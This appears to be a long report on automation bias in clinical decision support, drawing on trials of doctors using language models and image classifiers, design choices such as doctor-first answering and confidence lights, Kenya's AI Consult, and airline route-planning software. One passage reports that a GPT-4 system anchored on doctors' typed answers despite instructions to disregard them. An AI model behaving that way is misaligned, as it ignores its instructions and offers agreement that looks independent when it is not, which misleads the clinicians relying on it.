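The averages also include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the misleading cases. That is much better than the mammography results, although the tasks differ and these doctors could ignore the AI and look things up.

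### Wrong advice from a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have this effect. Qazi and colleagues' trial can't rule that out, because none of the doctors received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

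Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to how accurate the final diagnoses were. Both groups of doctors did much worse with inaccurate advice, regardless of its stated source. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as often. A survey of how much doctors trust a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use it.

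About 28% of the radiologists diagnosed both misleading cases correctly, and another 28% got both wrong. If the rest got one right, radiologists were correct in about half of the misleading cases. Among the internal and emergency medicine doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong, so by the same assumption they were correct in about 38% of the misleading cases.

Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who failed both misleading cases "susceptible" and suggest that some people consistently follow bad advice. Two cases are too few to show this. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of failing each case, a quarter of them would fail both, which is close to the 28% who did.

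The 2021 experiment largely supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. But it tested the label "AI" on advice written by people, not a language model's writing style. Sánchez thinks fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than an answer deserves, though he found no study that tested this directly.

Even if wrong advice does the same damage whether it comes from an AI tool or a colleague, the tool may give it much more often. Doctors usually ask a colleague about a case after they have looked at it themselves, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and they don't ask about every patient. An AI tool can give advice on every patient before the doctor has formed a view. Gaube and colleagues suggested that giving AI advice only on request might help, but in the trial in Pakistan, the AI's errors lowered doctors' scores even though consulting it was voluntary.

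### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to know what the AI would have suggested to doctors who never saw its advice.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, recorded how often doctors caught a wrong AI diagnosis. Thirteen family doctors in the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant produced suggestions without showing them to the doctor.

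The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of those (57%). In the 47 consultations where the suggestion was wrong but hidden from doctors, the doctor made the same error in 19 (40%). The adjusted difference of 17.0 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

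If doctors who saw the wrong suggestions would otherwise have made those errors at the same 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 errors would have happened without the AI, and seeing the suggestions would account for only about eight. The confidence interval allows for anywhere from none to about 19.

The AI assistant's only information was what was said in the consultation, so it and the doctor might independently make the same mistake. If the doctor never asked about a symptom, neither could take it into account. The doctor is unlikely to catch a mistake caused by their own incomplete questioning, so review is less useful than it would be if the two made unrelated errors.

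In the remaining consultations, where the AI's suggestion was right, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 73 of 89 cases (82%), compared with 47 of 73 (64%) for those who couldn't. Seeing a suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 16 or 17 when it was wrong. These are unadjusted figures from a small trial, but they suggest that the doctors moved towards the AI's answer without being very good at telling when it was right.

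Some studies count it as automation bias whenever a doctor's answer matches a wrong AI suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which residents (doctors in specialist training) read breast images, uses this definition. That definition includes residents who would have chosen the same wrong category without the AI. Unless a study also measures how doctors do without the AI, this count overstates how many errors the AI caused.

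Another way to deal with the problem is to have doctors answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 written multiple-choice questions to each of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. After answering each question alone, the doctors saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them. They judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

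In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor's answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%). In the other 17, they gave up their correct answer after seeing CORA's, which was most likely the reason they changed it.

The doctors caught 34% of CORA's wrong answers, giving the right final answer in 31 of 92 cases. In all 31, they had already chosen the right answer before seeing CORA's. The 64.6% figure is higher because it leaves out the questions that the doctor also got wrong at first. The published counts imply 44 of these, and the doctor's final answer was wrong in all of them.

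Doctors also abandoned correct answers more often when they thought that at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer. They did so in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought no source supported it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign these judgements at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A doctor who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been more willing to see support for it.

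### Experience and training

Experienced doctors generally resist wrong advice better than beginners, but experience does not reliably protect them. False marks on brain scans did not change the ratings of the most experienced readers, but very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The errors on the brain scans may have been easier to recognise. A specialist who knows how arteries normally vary can quickly dismiss a false mark, while assigning a BI-RADS category to a mammogram takes more judgement.

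Knowing the task seems to help doctors deal with wrong advice. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did better than internal and emergency doctors when the advice about an X-ray was wrong. Among the radiologists, those with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

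Less experienced doctors also gain more from AI when it is right. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on a health information forum, reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies that found larger benefits for junior clinicians than for senior ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study on finding collapsed lungs, notes that the doctors who gain the most from a correct alert may also suffer the most from a wrong one. Inexperience explains both effects, because a beginner makes more errors for the AI to correct but has less knowledge to check it against. The benefit is not confined to beginners, since the pneumothorax study also found a 42.6-point improvement among emergency medicine specialists in subtle cases.

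The Madrid trial appears to show the same pattern strongly. AI help raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points among the doctors who did worst without it and made no clear difference to the best. It raised accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest cases and lowered it by 7.7 on the easiest. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined hard cases as those that unaided doctors in the same trial often got wrong. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, the case would look hard and the AI would seem to have helped. The researchers describe these results as exploratory, and the true differences are probably smaller.

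The trial in Pakistan can't show whether training helps doctors catch wrong AI advice, because every doctor in it had taken the 20-hour course. It does show that trained doctors can still follow wrong advice. Measuring the effect of training would require comparing trained and untrained doctors facing the same errors. Gaube and colleagues propose more specific training, in which doctors practise on selected cases that show where a particular tool does well and where it fails, but they didn't test it.

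### Doctor alone, AI alone or both

Most advice from a good tool is right, and its benefits may outweigh the harm from its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, according to the review, though this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold.

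*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises reviews and meta-analyses of such studies, published in 2026 by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. On average, clinicians who used a language model did better on several measures of diagnosis than clinicians who didn't. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. There was a substantial risk of bias within the studies and of publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. The true average benefit may well be smaller than the published one.

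Beating an unaided doctor is also an easier test than beating the AI. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which was not limited to medicine, people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The analysis of 52 clinical studies in the HIFA post similarly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI rarely make up fully for each other's weaknesses. However, UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and one language model were more accurate than those of either alone.

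*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the most widely discussed trial of a language model, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024. Fifty doctors, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. The table compares their results with those of the Madrid and dermatology trials. Each trial measured accuracy differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

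| Trial | Model | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goh and colleagues** | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| **Cusacovich and colleagues** | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 74.6% | No significant difference from the doctors |
| **Chanda and colleagues** | Llama 4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87.5% |

In the GPT-4 trial, the two-point gain could easily have been chance. The confidence interval, from −4 to 8 points, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, clung to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but didn't test these explanations. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial by Goh and colleagues on decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. They still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

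The gain in the Madrid trial is larger and statistically significant, but the comparison favoured the AI. The unaided doctors could not look anything up, though they could in a real clinic. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and their answer counted as correct if any of the three was right. When only the first diagnosis counted, the improvement was 9.2 points and not significant. The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

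Seeing CORA's answer led doctors in the dermatology trial to correct 110 wrong answers and replace 23 right ones with wrong ones. The doctors became much more accurate but remained less accurate than CORA alone. Their final answers were wrong in 128 of the 736 decisions (17.4%), while CORA was wrong in 92 (12.5%).

Of those 128 errors, 67 came when CORA had given the right answer. In 61 of those 67, the doctor had also started with a wrong answer. These doctors therefore made slightly more errors by not taking correct advice than by failing to correct wrong advice, although automation bias gets most of the attention.

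The break-even test gives the same result. The doctors corrected 34% of CORA's errors and ended up wrong in 10.4% of the cases where it was right. At those rates, their review would have reduced errors only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time. But this was a written test, and doctors who could examine a patient would have evidence that CORA lacked.

AI assistance has worked better when doctors could easily check its output. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers with about the same rate of false positives. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of software that marks possible growths on live colonoscopy video. Doctors' adenoma detection rate (how often they find growths that can turn into cancer) was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it in a trial of 685 patients, and 29.1% with it and 20.3% without it in a trial of 1,058. Neither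 trial measured whether the software reduced cancer cases or deaths, and in the first trial most of the gain came from small growths.

AI help with images improves doctors' results, but help with diagnostic reasoning has often added less than expected from the model's own score. Sánchez suggests this is because a doctor can inspect a marked spot in seconds, while judging a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The GPT-4 trial did not test this hypothesis.

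All four models in the table are well behind the best ones available in October 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and Llama 4 Scout from 2025. Their age matters less for the trial in Pakistan, where the researchers inserted the errors themselves, but a great deal for any claim that doctors with AI do as well as AI alone. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA with GPT-5, it correctly answered 93.0% of the 2,207 dermatology questions for which it had found enough evidence. If doctors had caught its errors and rejected its correct answers at the same rates as in the trial, about 14% of their final answers would have been wrong, twice the model's own error rate. Doctors would probably come to trust a better model more, so they would reject fewer correct answers but also catch fewer errors.

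## When to show doctors the AI's answer, and what to show with it

In the dermatology trial, doctors answered each question before they saw the AI's answer. In the Madrid trial, the AI's suggestions appeared on screen while the doctor was still talking to the patient. A hospital can often choose between these arrangements without changing the AI model. It can also decide whether to show a confidence figure or an explanation with the answer.

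### AI first or doctor first

Seeing the AI's answer first can save the doctor work and suggest a diagnosis that the doctor would not have considered. It can also pull the doctor's own judgement towards that answer, an effect called anchoring. Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer avoids this, but it takes longer, and the doctor may then be reluctant to change that judgement.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing doctors an AI's analysis first with showing it after they had answered. Seventy US doctors, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the system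 along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the system could also compare the doctor's diagnoses with its own and criticize each.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The three-point difference in final scores could have been chance (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a real decision.

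This is some evidence for putting the AI first, but the trial was a poor test of anchoring. A trial would need wrong advice to show the harm from anchoring, and the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's analysis. The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors who relied on it usually gained. The rise from 75% to 82% may be partly due to doctors rechecking their own work, since no group revised its answers without the AI. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the doctor-first cases and fell in 12.

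Letting doctors answer first also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Everett and colleagues think the model was anchoring on what the doctor had typed, sometimes despite instructions to disregard it. If so, its agreement gave the doctor little new evidence. Software could prevent this by sending the model only the case and withholding its answer until the doctor has responded.

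Image classifiers don't have this problem because they work from the image alone. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, first-year residents diagnosed children's X-rays without the AI and then with it. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%. Each resident missed an average of 129 fractures without the AI and 100 with it.

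People in experiments do show the expected reluctance to change an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation. This reluctance is helpful if confident people are usually right. But *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken.

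### Showing the AI's answer only when it disagrees

A hospital can also have the AI check the doctor's answer in the background and show its own answer only when the two differ. The alert in the German mammography programme worked roughly this way. This method interrupts doctors less and gives them no chance to copy the AI's answer, but a doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI gets no warning.

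An experiment from outside medicine shows the drawback of that silence. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants saw its answer immediately for a third of their pairs and never for another third. For the rest, they gave a first answer and saw the AI's only if it contradicted theirs. The table shows the results as shares of all decisions in each arrangement.

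| | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer matched a wrong AI answer** | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| **Final answer rejected a right AI answer** | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| **Final answer correct** | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between showing the AI's answer at once and showing it only when it contradicted a person's first answer. With the second method, when the AI contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer 84% of the time. But for about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, the participant had already made the same mistake, so no advice appeared. People therefore caught about 62% of the AI's errors with this method, compared with 72% when they saw the AI's answer at once.

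People also kept their own wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted it. They still rejected correct AI answers less often overall than when they saw the AI's answer immediately, because most of their first answers already agreed with it.

The participants were wrong about 25.6% of the pairs that the AI got wrong and 10.6% of the pairs it got right. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, both would have been wrong on about 0.9% of pairs. Both were in fact wrong on 1.9%, so showing the AI's advice only when it disagreed with the participant left about twice as many errors unquestioned as a designer would predict from the two error rates alone.

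Kokje and colleagues also tested advice on request, which Gaube and colleagues had suggested for doctors. The 80 participants asked for the AI's answer on 26.5% of pairs, mostly, it seems, when they were unsure. They followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, but their overall accuracy was about the same. All these experiments tested members of the public making simple yes-or-no decisions. With a list of diagnoses, the software also needs a rule for what counts as a disagreement, such as whether "viral infection" conflicts with "influenza".

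When a doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor still has to work out who is right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a Singapore study, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents and 55% of those with consultants. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones brittle. Doctors did much better there. When at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. Agreement among five radiologists is stronger evidence than one radiologist's opinion, but the difference also suggests that a junior mammogram reader and a specialist in a rare bone disease shouldn't react to a disagreement in the same way.

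### Confidence signals

If some of an AI tool's answers are less reliable than others, a confidence signal could show doctors which ones to check most carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the group in Pakistan that ran the 2025 wrong-advice trial, tested this idea. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. The trial partly repeated the 2025 design, but this time one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light confidence signal for each recommendation.

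Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the colour of the light, according to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Doctors who saw both the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or quite large. Because they saw both, the result doesn't show which one helped. It also doesn't show how doctors responded when the light was wrong.

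The errors in the trial may also have been easier for the light to flag than those in a clinic would be, because other models can probably recognise an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one made by a similar model. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that rated ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. If all three have learned the same mistaken rule from similar medical texts, they may confidently approve a wrong answer.

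Suppose that doctors catch 50% of wrong recommendations without a warning light. With one, they catch 80% of the errors marked red, but they become less careful elsewhere and catch only 20% of the unmarked errors. If the light turns red for 70% of errors, doctors catch 62% of all errors. If it turns red for only 30%, they catch 38%, which is worse than having no light. In this example, the light helps only if it marks more than half of the errors.

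Experiments suggest that misleading numbers from AI affect less experienced doctors' decisions more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the AI's risk estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it didn't. Advanced residents' scores barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. If half of the residents were at each stage, as the figures suggest, the beginners' scores fell from about 77% to 45%. Residents overall had much less confidence in the misleading estimates, so many seem to have sensed a problem but couldn't correct it.

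Confidence signals can also make people reject more correct advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Half saw only the advice, and the other half also saw a chart of the model's uncertainty. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy to 79% to produce enough errors to study. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

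| | No AI | Plain AI advice | AI advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right drug, AI approves it** | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| **Wrong drug, AI rejects it** | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| **Wrong drug, AI approves it** | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| **Right drug, AI rejects it** | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against advice to approve the wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group made only 30 decisions. The difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions, which is very weak evidence. In the first row, which has far more data, pharmacists who saw the uncertainty chart rejected 5.9% of correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved, compared with 0.8% for those who saw plain advice.

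Overall, pharmacists made slightly more correct decisions with plain advice (94.2%) than with the uncertainty chart (93.1%). This gap could be larger in a real pharmacy, where the AI would be right about 98% of the time and most bottles would belong in the first row. A pharmacist might still accept many extra checks to prevent one patient from getting the wrong medicine.

### Explanations

An explanation could help a doctor reject wrong advice by exposing the faulty step behind it, but it could also make the advice more convincing. Of the studies that Kokje and colleagues review, some found that explanations improved decisions and others found no effect. In others, including one by Jacobs and colleagues on how clinicians choose antidepressants, people followed wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation.

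Explanations raise people's confidence more readily than their accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* first answered on their own, then saw the AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation for it. Adding the explanation did not make them more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

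These results may not apply fully to doctors, who know more about their subject than the participants in most such experiments. But cited sources may have had a similar effect on the dermatologists in the CORA trial.

An explanation is probably most useful when checking it is easier than solving the case, as when the explanation is a mark on an X-ray. A doctor who doesn't know a rare disease may be unable to check an argument for diagnosing it. This fits a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Kokje and colleagues, which found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones, the kind doctors need the most help with.

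The content of an explanation matters too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people would switch answers, and that its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. The paper also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues as showing that people make better use of explanations that reveal where and why the AI might fail. An explanation of a diagnosis could list the findings that don't fit, or a test result that would rule it out, as well as the findings in its favour.

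Designers can also ask doctors to reflect before accepting advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids to reflection and found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow its advice when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which provides primary care in and around Nairobi, runs the 16 Kenyan clinics whose language model sometimes gave harmful advice. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. The clinician forms a judgement first, and the AI interrupts only if it finds a serious problem.

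An earlier version of Penda's software gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. Penda then made the check automatic. When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes to the model. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks moderate concerns that the clinician can choose to read, and a red alert marks a serious problem that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

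Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Doctors can therefore revise an independent first judgement more easily before they have told anyone about it. Penda also had to make the alerts less strict about missing details in a patient's history, since clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often.

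Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Korom and colleagues work for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, which makes the tool's model.

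The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group during the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians were learning from the tool. The clinicians may also have been learning what to type, because the AI has access only to the notes. For example, a missing vital sign sets off an alert that disappears once the number is recorded.

The later randomised trial, which found better records but no significant drop in treatment failure, gives some support to both explanations. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower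 to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit to patients. It found no difference in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, where better decisions might have shown up first.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel considered the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision was justified in only 284 cases.

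At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved good advice, even if every neutral or unsafe alert led to an unjustified decision. So failing to act on correct advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice, as in the dermatology trial. Some clinicians may have had reasons for not acting that the panel couldn't see in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Still, a compulsory pop-up can only ensure that a clinician clicks on the advice.

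Still, the tool can help individual clinicians catch something important. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child whose condition she would have missed "on any other day". After AI Consult's warning, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

### A thyroid nodule at 5%

Suppose a doctor examines a lump in a patient's thyroid, the gland at the front of the neck, and puts the risk of cancer at 5%. An AI tool then flags the ultrasound images as suspicious. The tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, so it flags 90% of cancers and 20% of harmless lumps.

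Among 1,000 patients like this one, 50 have cancer and the tool flags 45 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 who don't. A flagged patient's risk is therefore 45 out of 235, or about 19%. The same calculation in odds is

odds after the flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = (5/95) × (0.90/0.20) ≈ 0.24,

which is again a risk of about 19%.

This assumes that the doctor and the AI err independently, so that the tool is as accurate on lumps the doctor considers low-risk as on any others. But the cancers in this group looked harmless to the doctor, and the AI may be more likely to miss them too. If the tool catches only 60% of them and still flags 20% of harmless lumps, a flag raises the risk to about 14%. The risk would be higher if the tool also raised fewer false alarms in this group. The doctor needs to know the tool's accuracy on lumps that doctors rate as low-risk, which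 a developer's overall accuracy figure doesn't provide.

The order of the two judgements matters here too. If the doctor had seen the flag first, the initial estimate might have been 15% instead of 5%. Using the flag again in the calculation would then count the same evidence twice and give a risk of 44%. Writing down the 5% before looking at the AI's result prevents this.

The doctor must now decide whether the risk is high enough to justify a needle biopsy, which takes a few cells from the lump for testing. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile above a risk of 1 in 11, or about 9%. The original 5% was below that threshold, but 14% and 19% are both above it, so the flag should change the decision even if the doctor and the AI share some errors.

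Before ordering the biopsy, the doctor should look at the images again and check evidence that the AI did not have, such as earlier scans, family history, past radiation to the neck and swollen lymph nodes. If none of this lowers the risk enough, the patient should have the biopsy. The flag alone wouldn't justify surgery, since about four in five flagged lumps are harmless. If the doctor had started from a risk of 1%, the same flag would have raised it to only about 4%, and the doctor could reasonably have skipped the biopsy and scanned the lump again later.

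## How flight dispatchers and couriers review planned routes

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines plan a flight themselves before deciding whether to use an alternative from Flyways, a program made by the start-up Air Space Intelligence. Similarly, doctors in some trials recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Alaska first tried Flyways in 2020. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence now also works with Delta and United. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has given the start-up an $875 million contract to help plan traffic across the country.

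### How Flyways proposes a route

Without Flyways, dispatchers seldom build a route from scratch. They pick from a short list of prepared routes, such as one from Seattle to Boston for days with a strong westerly wind and another for a southerly wind (Kahn, 2021, *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*). They usually do this about two hours before take-off, after collecting forecasts and airspace notices from a dozen databases. Each dispatcher typically has about 20 flights to plan, according to Kwon, a science journalist.

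Flyways puts this information on one screen and adds a traffic forecast. It can estimate eight or more hours ahead where every other aircraft will be, how storms will form or clear, and where congestion will build up. It then links navigation points into a new route for the flight, taking Alaska's other flights into account so that two dispatchers don't unknowingly send aircraft to Boston at the same moment. Parts of the software learned from past weather, traffic and dispatchers' decisions, and others learned by trial and error in a simulator.

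The dispatcher analyses the flight and chooses a preferred plan, according to Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*. If the AI tool, Flyways, finds a more efficient route, the dispatcher sees an alert, which might suggest a slight change of course to catch a better wind and save seven minutes. The dispatcher accepts or ignores the suggestion and files the plan with the FAA, which can still refuse the route.

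Kwon describes the alerts as arriving while the dispatcher is still planning, so the first judgement may not always be finished. An experiment published in 1997, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, suggests that this timing matters. Twenty-seven dispatchers and 30 pilots used three versions of a flight-planning tool. When the computer made a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation, it affected how that person understood the situation and judged the alternatives. A poor suggestion could push them strongly towards a poor decision. Anchoring in flight planning therefore looks much like anchoring in diagnosis, and an alert that appears after the plan is complete should be safer than one that interrupts planning.

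### What a dispatcher can check

Dispatchers consider current and predicted weather, reported turbulence, the aircraft's performance, safety policies, air traffic control rules and traffic volume, according to Alaska Business' *Alaska Airlines Partners with Airspace Intelligence to Optimize Air Traffic Flow* (2021). Pasha Saleh, who ran the project at Alaska, gave Kahn two typical reasons for declining a proposed route. The route may head straight for a storm that the software predicts will clear by the time the aircraft arrives, or the dispatcher may know that the FAA prefers other routes and will probably refuse this one.

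A dispatcher can be right to decline a route even when the forecast behind it is probably correct. Suppose a route saves 7 minutes if a storm clears but adds 40 if it doesn't, because the aircraft has to fly around it. On time alone, the route is worth taking only if the chance that the storm persists is below 7 in 47, or about 15%. A dispatcher who puts the chance at 20% should decline, even though the storm will clear four times out of five. Any extra danger to the aircraft lowers the acceptable chance. An airline that counted every cleared storm as a mistaken rejection would therefore judge its dispatchers unfairly.

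Traffic is much harder to check. Saleh compares working out how all the day's flights will interact to solving nine Rubik's Cubes at once. In Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*, he says a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to devise one of the software's routes, so 20 flights would take at least ten hours. Dispatchers can't redo the calculation, so they have to look for particular problems, mainly in the weather. This seems sensible, since a wrong traffic forecast mostly wastes time and fuel, but it means nobody really reviews that forecast before departure.

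Dispatchers' accounts are mixed. Brad Ward, a longtime dispatcher at Alaska Airlines, says in the airline's own *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways* that the new tools let dispatchers make informed decisions quickly and more precisely. The anonymous posts in *Using AI at Alaska*, a thread on an aviation careers forum, are less enthusiastic. One poster wrote that the routes did not save as much time as promised, that dispatchers were too busy to keep checking, and that the software did not account for thunderstorms and turbulence. Two others replied that this was wrong or partly wrong. One liked the program but called its weather avoidance basically useless. The other explained that it plans routes using the predicted height of storm clouds rather than the whole area of rain on the radar, so the routes pass closer to storms than a dispatcher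 might like.

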